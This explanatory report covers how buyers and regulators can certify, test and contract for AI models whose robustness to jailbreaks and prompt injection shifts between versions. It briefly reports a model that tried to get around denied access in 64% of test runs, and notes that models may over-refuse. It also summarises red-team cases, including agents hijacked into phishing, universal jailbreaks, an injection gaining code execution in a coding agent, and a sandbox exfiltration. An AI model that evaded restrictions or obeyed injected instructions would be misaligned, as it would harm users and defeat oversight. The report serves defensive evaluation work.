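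CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the obvious source of a common test. It measures the security of AI models but doesn't certify them. In one evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, and that in some cases attackers more easily got agents to send phishing emails, run malware or hand over users' login details. CAISI also helped analyze Gray Swan's second contest and receives data from it, which it can use to improve its own tests. Because CAISI wants those tests to keep changing as attackers do, a certificate based on them would need to state which edition was used.

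### A private certificate with a quarterly test

AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's certificate for AI agents, comes closer to what a buyer wants to know. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, describes more than 50 safeguards, quarterly third-party testing and a certificate that lasts a year.

AIUC runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors. One auditor is the British certification company BSI, which checks a vendor's policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from the firm Schellman discuss insurance through Lloyd's of London. This insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it has something to lose if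 a certified agent fails. Few auditors have such a direct interest in being right, but AIUC also needs vendors to keep buying certificates.

The notes for the episode describe the result as pass or fail, after "thousands of adversarial scans". How much a pass means depends on the threshold. Even if passing required blocking all of 3,000 independent attacks, the true success rate for attacks could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

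The quarterly timetable has an advantage over the EU's rules because nobody has to decide what counts as a change. Any point release, retuned classifier or new fallback introduced since the last test will be in place for the next one. The auditing firm Sensiba starts by defining the agent it is assessing and reviewing the agent's architecture, so the description of what the certificate covers should include any fallback.

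But a quarter can be longer than the time between model versions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Suppose a vendor's agent always uses the newest version, new versions arrive every ten weeks, and tests take place every 13 weeks regardless of releases. The current version is then five weeks old on average, so the chance that it has been tested is 5/13. The agent therefore runs on an untested version about 62% of the time, while its certificate remains valid throughout. Monthly tests would cut this to roughly 22%, and a test at every release would eliminate it.

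### Two older answers

Makers of conventional security products faced the version problem long before AI developers did. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Federal agencies have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Each validation names the exact versions it covers, so a maker that changes its module has to submit the new version. Approval is fairly quick if the change doesn't affect security. If the change affects less than 30% of the security-relevant features, a laboratory retests only part of the module. Larger changes require a full validation.

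Because of this strictness, a maker that repairs a security hole has a safer product without a valid certificate, and customers bound by the rule may keep using the unsafe one. The programme now has a faster route for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities. A version-specific certificate for AI would create the same problem more often, since a developer may want to adjust a filter within hours of learning about a new attack.

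Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, has a less strict approach called assurance continuity. The maker analyzes every change and its effect on the evidence behind the certificate. If the certifying body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without another evaluation. A major change leads to a re-evaluation, which can reuse results for the parts that haven't changed.

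Several features of these regimes would suit AI. A FIPS validation applies only to the module within a defined boundary, and a product that contains a validated module isn't itself validated. A certificate for an AI model could likewise list the model version, classifiers, fallback and thinking setting. OpenAI would then have needed two certificates in August, because it offered two different models under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. A recruiting tool built on either model would have needed its own certificate.

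Common Criteria also separates the effect of a product change from the effect of new attacks. When a certifying body extends a certificate after a minor change, it doesn't vouch for the product's resistance to attacks discovered since the original evaluation. The maker can ask for a separate reassessment of the same version against current attacks. AI models need this kind of reassessment too. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, even though the version number stayed the same.

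Deciding in advance which changes are minor doesn't carry over to AI models. A software engineer can often show that a redesigned menu has no connection to the encryption code, and a laboratory can check the encryption against known correct answers. Nobody can trace the effects of a round of training through a model in this way. Training that makes a model more willing to answer medical questions may also change how it responds to a persuasive fraudster. FIPS's 30% limit has no useful equivalent either, because a small adjustment to a model can have a large effect on one kind of request.

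Fable 5.1 would have been a difficult case for a Common Criteria analyst. This point release resisted injections much better than Fable 5 but did worse against persuasion, and an analysis written before testing could easily have missed one or both differences. Testing would therefore have to come first, and the analyst would use the results to judge whether the change was minor. The EU code's lighter tests could work for this if the developer ran them at every update. Changes to classifiers are easier to assess, because a tester can replay the same attacks on the same model with the old classifier and the new one.

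A quick test will miss many regressions, however. The more robust a model is, the more attacks a tester needs to check whether its successor has become twice as vulnerable. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against the old version and 10% against the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 435 independent attacks on each version. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the number rises to about 4,700.

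### A floor instead of a ranking

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its July 2026 ranking. The standard is a minimum that every frontier model should meet, whatever its rank, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it in public procurement. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, a model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably get it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

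The listed kinds are the 67 techniques FAR.AI used for its ranking, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The standard requires only defences that some developers already use, such as input and output filters, monitors of the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's. FAR.AI regards failure as a sign of too little investment, since other companies have already solved the problem.

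The main argument for a minimum standard is that attackers can switch models. Somebody who can't get help with a weapon from Claude or GPT may get it from Gemini or Grok, so one excellent model does little to protect the public from a weak one. A procurement rule would give the developers of weaker models a financial reason to improve.

A floor also depends less on whether rankings last. A buyer needs the next version to stay above the floor, but it doesn't matter if a rival's model overtakes that version. Claude and GPT had no universal jailbreaks in either generation FAR.AI tested, while the order of developers in injection tests changed considerably during 2026. A vendor can also lose first place only because a competitor improved, which is a poor reason to cancel a contract.

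The test may also be simple enough for a public agency to repeat. For the two weak models, the ten combinations of model and domain ranked in nearly the same order under FAR.AI's random attacks as under its expert's attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). So a simple automated search is enough to find the weak spots, at least in models that are easy to break.

FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, and other tests support this. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by someone who worked on FAR.AI's study, reports a universal jailbreak that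 gets help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in any of the three. The standard can identify developers that have neglected common attacks, but it can't show that the others would stop an expert.

The standard also ignores jailbreaks that aren't universal. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber requests. If officials will withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, a standard that counts only universal ones won't settle whether a model is acceptable.

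A more practical objection is that a model can pass by refusing too much. CNAS notes that Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. A public health laboratory that asks about dangerous bacteria every day might find such a model useless. A procurement rule would therefore also need to limit how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

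The standard would also need to specify how many attacks to try. Suppose one in a thousand random combinations is a universal jailbreak for some model. A tester who tries 1,000 combinations will find none 37% of the time, and the model will pass. A tester who tries 10,000 will almost always find at least one. Two agencies could therefore apply the same standard to the same version and reach opposite decisions.

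Developers could train their models on the published list of techniques, as FAR.AI wants them to. Testers can make it harder for a model to learn only the test by drawing a new sample from the 100 million combinations each time. But new kinds of attack would still require a new edition of the standard, and a pass under version 1.0 wouldn't count as a pass under the new edition.

A pass can also become outdated quickly, since three of the four companies' entries in FAR.AI's test changed within two weeks. FAR.AI promises updates for major releases, but not for point releases, new classifiers or changes of fallback. A procurement rule could require a new test after any of these changes.

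The rule would also have to specify how people use the model. FAR.AI sent its attacks as chat messages and ran most models at high reasoning levels, which generally make models harder to jailbreak. Davies found that robustness also varies with the type of access. An agency would therefore learn little from a pass about an agent that reads the agency's email.

Any limit a government adopted now would largely be one organisation's choice. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or to compare them across models. Anthropic likewise writes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. FAR.AI's threshold of 75% is easy to apply, but a government that took seriously an attack that works on 75% of weapons requests would hardly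 accept one that works on 70%.

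## How buyers can test and contract for models that change

Most of these rules set no maximum attack success rate, so each buyer has to choose one and check after every update whether the model still meets it. The developers' own documents are the easiest place to start, although little in them is comparable.

### What the developers publish

The table updates VentureBeat's March and June 2026 comparisons of injection results with the September cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and adds xAI's card for Grok 4.

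| Document | Injection results | Repeated attempts? | With and without safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Four surfaces, plus Gray Swan's benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Its own tests, plus Gray Swan's benchmark | On Gray Swan's benchmark | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 | "Increased resistance", without rates | No | No |
| Meta, guardrail software (as of June 2026) | AgentDojo | No | Yes |
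| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | One rate on AgentDojo | No | No |

Buyers can compare only two of the figures here, both from Gray Swan's benchmark (1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts). OpenAI's safeguards were on in that test, while Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards were off, so the gap between the products may be wider.

Meta used AgentDojo to test how much its guardrail software helps (attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75%), while xAI used it to test a model.

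Jailbreak figures are even harder to compare. Anthropic mostly reports how often a model responds harmlessly to plain harmful requests. OpenAI reports the share of fixed jailbreaks that a model resists, and separately tests whether it withstands all of a series of attacks in conversation. To compare the two companies on jailbreaks, a buyer has to use outside tests such as FAR.AI's or Cisco's.

Even one developer's figures for one model can change from card to card. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch, so they may not describe the version a customer is running. It also revises its tests. In the September card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around restrictions such as denied access in 64% of test runs. The October figure was 34%, according to 鲍's Chinese news article on the GPT-6 launch, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI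 had updated some of these tests in between, which probably explains the drop.

These rates don't measure a particular company's chance of suffering a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's. That chance also depends on how often the company is attacked and what its agent can do. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface without a published rate as untested and to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their setup.

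### Pinning a version

A buyer can postpone the problem by pinning a version, which means requesting a release by its exact name instead of taking the newest one. The model then shouldn't change until the buyer has tested its successor.

Developers sometimes change which model a dated name refers to. In May 2025, Google pointed the dated name of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview at a newer model, so customers who had pinned the March version got the May one without asking for it. Buyers should expect better of a full release than of a preview, but it is still worth checking what the supplier promises.

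Providers also retire pinned versions. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough for a buyer who can test a replacement in three weeks, but not for a hospital or ministry whose approval process takes six months. Before signing a contract, buyers should compare the notice period with the time they need to test and approve a replacement.

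The bigger limitation of pinning is that a version name usually fixes the model but not the safeguards around it. The developer can retune a classifier or replace a fallback without changing the name. Many buyers welcome this because it lets the developer block new attacks quickly, but a test of a pinned version can then go out of date. The test can also go out of date as attacks improve.

### What to put in the contract

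A clause requiring notice of changes should cover classifiers, fallbacks and default settings as well as the model. Even Gray Swan missed the change in Anthropic's default thinking setting. But a developer shouldn't have to wait 60 days before blocking an attack that is already circulating. The clause might therefore require advance notice of a new model, but allow notice of a filter change within a few days after it is made.

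Notice of a model change is useful only if the buyer then retests, whether or not the law requires it. Even a point release can be less robust than the version before it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance regress in both models and partly fixed the problem by adjusting what they refuse.

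Testing a preview isn't enough either. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biology classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, so a customer who tested only those would have missed the change, while one who tested the early variant without classifiers would have had an out-of-date result by launch.

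A buyer can also write a maximum attack success rate into the contract, but this is difficult. Suppose the limit is 2% within 15 attempts on the current edition of Gray Swan's benchmark. Opus 5 would have met that limit exactly in July but exceeded it in September, at 4.8%, because the attacks had changed. If the contract freezes the July attacks instead, the vendor can train on them, and the figure gradually becomes a worse measure of how well the model resists new attacks. A vendor that agrees to fresh attacks takes on the risk that attackers improve, and will probably charge for it or refuse.

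Such a clause is easier to agree on if the remedy is modest, such as the right to stay on the old version for longer or to leave without a penalty, rather than damages. The contract would still need to name the surface, the safeguards, the thinking setting and who judges the attacks. VentureBeat suggests two simpler conditions for a request for proposals. The vendor must have tested the model with an attacker that adapts to it, and an outside party must have tried to break it. These conditions are easier to verify than a rate, but a vendor can meet both and still have a weak model.

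A second supplier lets the buyer switch models when an upgrade fails its test or a model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did within days of its launch. It is less useful as a defence against attackers, because attacks that break the most robust model often work on its rivals too. It also roughly doubles the testing, because the buyer has to keep testing the reserve model after approving it, as it may change as much as the main one.

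### How large a test has to be

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to enter claims into web forms. The insurer will accept a model only if attacks succeed within 15 attempts in at most 2% of its scenarios. It wants a test that usually passes a model with a true rate of 1% and usually rejects one with a true rate of 4%.

The insurer makes up to 15 attempts at each scenario and counts the scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. The model passes if no more than 2% of the scenarios break. If the scenarios are independent, the binomial formula gives these chances of passing:

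| Scenarios | Breaks allowed | Model with a true rate of 1% passes | Model with a true rate of 4% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 75% | 32% |
| 50 | 1 | 91% | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 92% | 23% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 10% |
| 400 | 8 | 98% | 2% |

With 28 scenarios, the size of Gray Swan's July benchmark, the insurer would accept the worse model about a third of the time and reject the better one a quarter of the time. It would need about 200 scenarios, or up to 3,000 attempts, to make both mistakes reasonably rare. Even then, a model with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass 63% of the time, so the test is unreliable in close cases.

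Writing 200 realistic scenarios is most of the work, but repeating a smaller set gives less information per run, because a scenario that breaks once will tend to break again. If the insurer writes 40 scenarios and runs the 15-attempt test on each of them five times, it has 200 results. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the variance is three times that of 200 independent results, so they give only as much information as about 67 independent ones. To match the 200-scenario test, the insurer would need to run 120 scenarios five times each, which could take up to 9,000 attempts.

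Suppose the insurer saves money by using somebody else's general test of 200 scenarios, with 80 for coding, 80 for tool use and 40 for computer use. An upgrade breaks in none of the coding scenarios, one of the tool-use scenarios and three of the computer-use scenarios. The overall rate is four out of 200, or 2%, so the upgrade passes. But the insurer's agent only does computer use, where the rate is 7.5%. If the true computer-use rate were 2%, three or more breaks in 40 would happen less than 5% of the time.

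The insurer should delay the upgrade until it has tested another 160 computer-use scenarios. It should also run the old version on the same attacks, because keeping that version is safer only if it does better. If the old version retires before the testing is finished, the agent could fill in the forms and an employee could submit them.

Fable 5.1 would have put the insurer in this position, because on Gray Swan's September benchmark it met the 2% limit overall but not in computer use.

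### No successes in 720 attempts, then ten in fifteen

A well-designed test can still miss an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run in auto mode instead of asking the user to approve each action. Before making this mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try injections against it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 did equally well.

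On August 26, less than six weeks after the date of the tested version, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. He had designed it for this product, and it let him run his own code on the user's machine. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that two variants of the attack each worked in three out of five runs and a third worked in four out of five, for a total of ten out of 15. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive.

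Small samples can't explain the difference. With no successes in 720 independent attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.4%. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises that limit to about 4%. For ten successes in 15 attempts, the 95% interval is about 38% to 88%. Anthropic may have changed the product in between, but the difference in attacks is a likelier explanation. The 4% limit applies to attacks like those Trajectory Labs used, which it had developed against the older Opus 4.7. Rehberger could keep revising one attack until it got past the current product.

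The zero in the commissioned test was also a poor measure of what auto mode adds. With safeguards off, the three Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Another test in the same announcement was more informative for buyers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it.

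Anthropic replied to Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, reported by The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". In its August announcement, Anthropic also warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. So a customer can't treat the 0% figure as a promise from Anthropic.

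OpenAI's score in the same test became outdated even faster. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent safeguard in Codex. Anthropic published that figure three weeks after the date of the tested version, and by then OpenAI had released a new version of the safeguard.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine and to the internet. VentureBeat likewise advises buyers to limit what an agent can access and do. These limits have an advantage over a buyer's other options because they are enforced outside the model and stay in place when the model changes. If the insurer's agent can approve at most 20 payments a day of up to $500 each, an attacker can steal at most $10,000 a day through it, whatever the attack success rate.

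They have limits too, because an agent that handles email has to be able to send it, and an attacker can use whatever the agent is allowed to do. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, PromptArmor used a prompt injection to steal a user's files through an internet address the sandbox allowed. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, the winner of Gray Swan's second contest.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when people have to give it constantly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was clearly dangerous. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode stopped the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but the decline is believable, and Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of permission requests. Users rejected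 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones.

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces support having models ask for confirmation at selected points. Instructions to pause before steps such as purchases cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests relied on ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so they are only indirect evidence about injection. The instructions also work only if the model follows them, unlike a payment limit that the insurer's own software enforces.

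### When a vendor's record is enough

A ten-person firm won't write 200 scenarios, and it has no leverage over a developer's contract. The vendor's record may be better evidence than any test the firm could run. If it ran 20 scenarios and accepted only models with no breaks, it would still accept a model with a true break rate of 4% about 44% of the time. Gray Swan's September benchmark used about 1,800 attacks by experienced people, and its results are free to read.

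A developer's record can also be useful without predicting who will rank first. A buyer who chose Anthropic because it had led nearly every earlier injection ranking would have got the third-best developer in FrontierBreach, with a 10.0% failure rate. The newest models from five of the eight developers tested failed between 15% and 50% of the time. Avoiding those models matters more to a small firm than picking the best of the top three.

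A small test can still catch a very vulnerable model. A model that breaks in 27% of scenarios, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the September benchmark, would get through 20 similar scenarios without breaking only about once in 540 tries. So the firm could choose among the developers near the top of the latest outside ranking for its surface, use the developer's own product with its safeguards on, and try 20 scenarios after each upgrade. A company like the insurer has more reason to run a full test, because its agent handles money and may face attackers who design an attack for one particular product, as Rehberger did.
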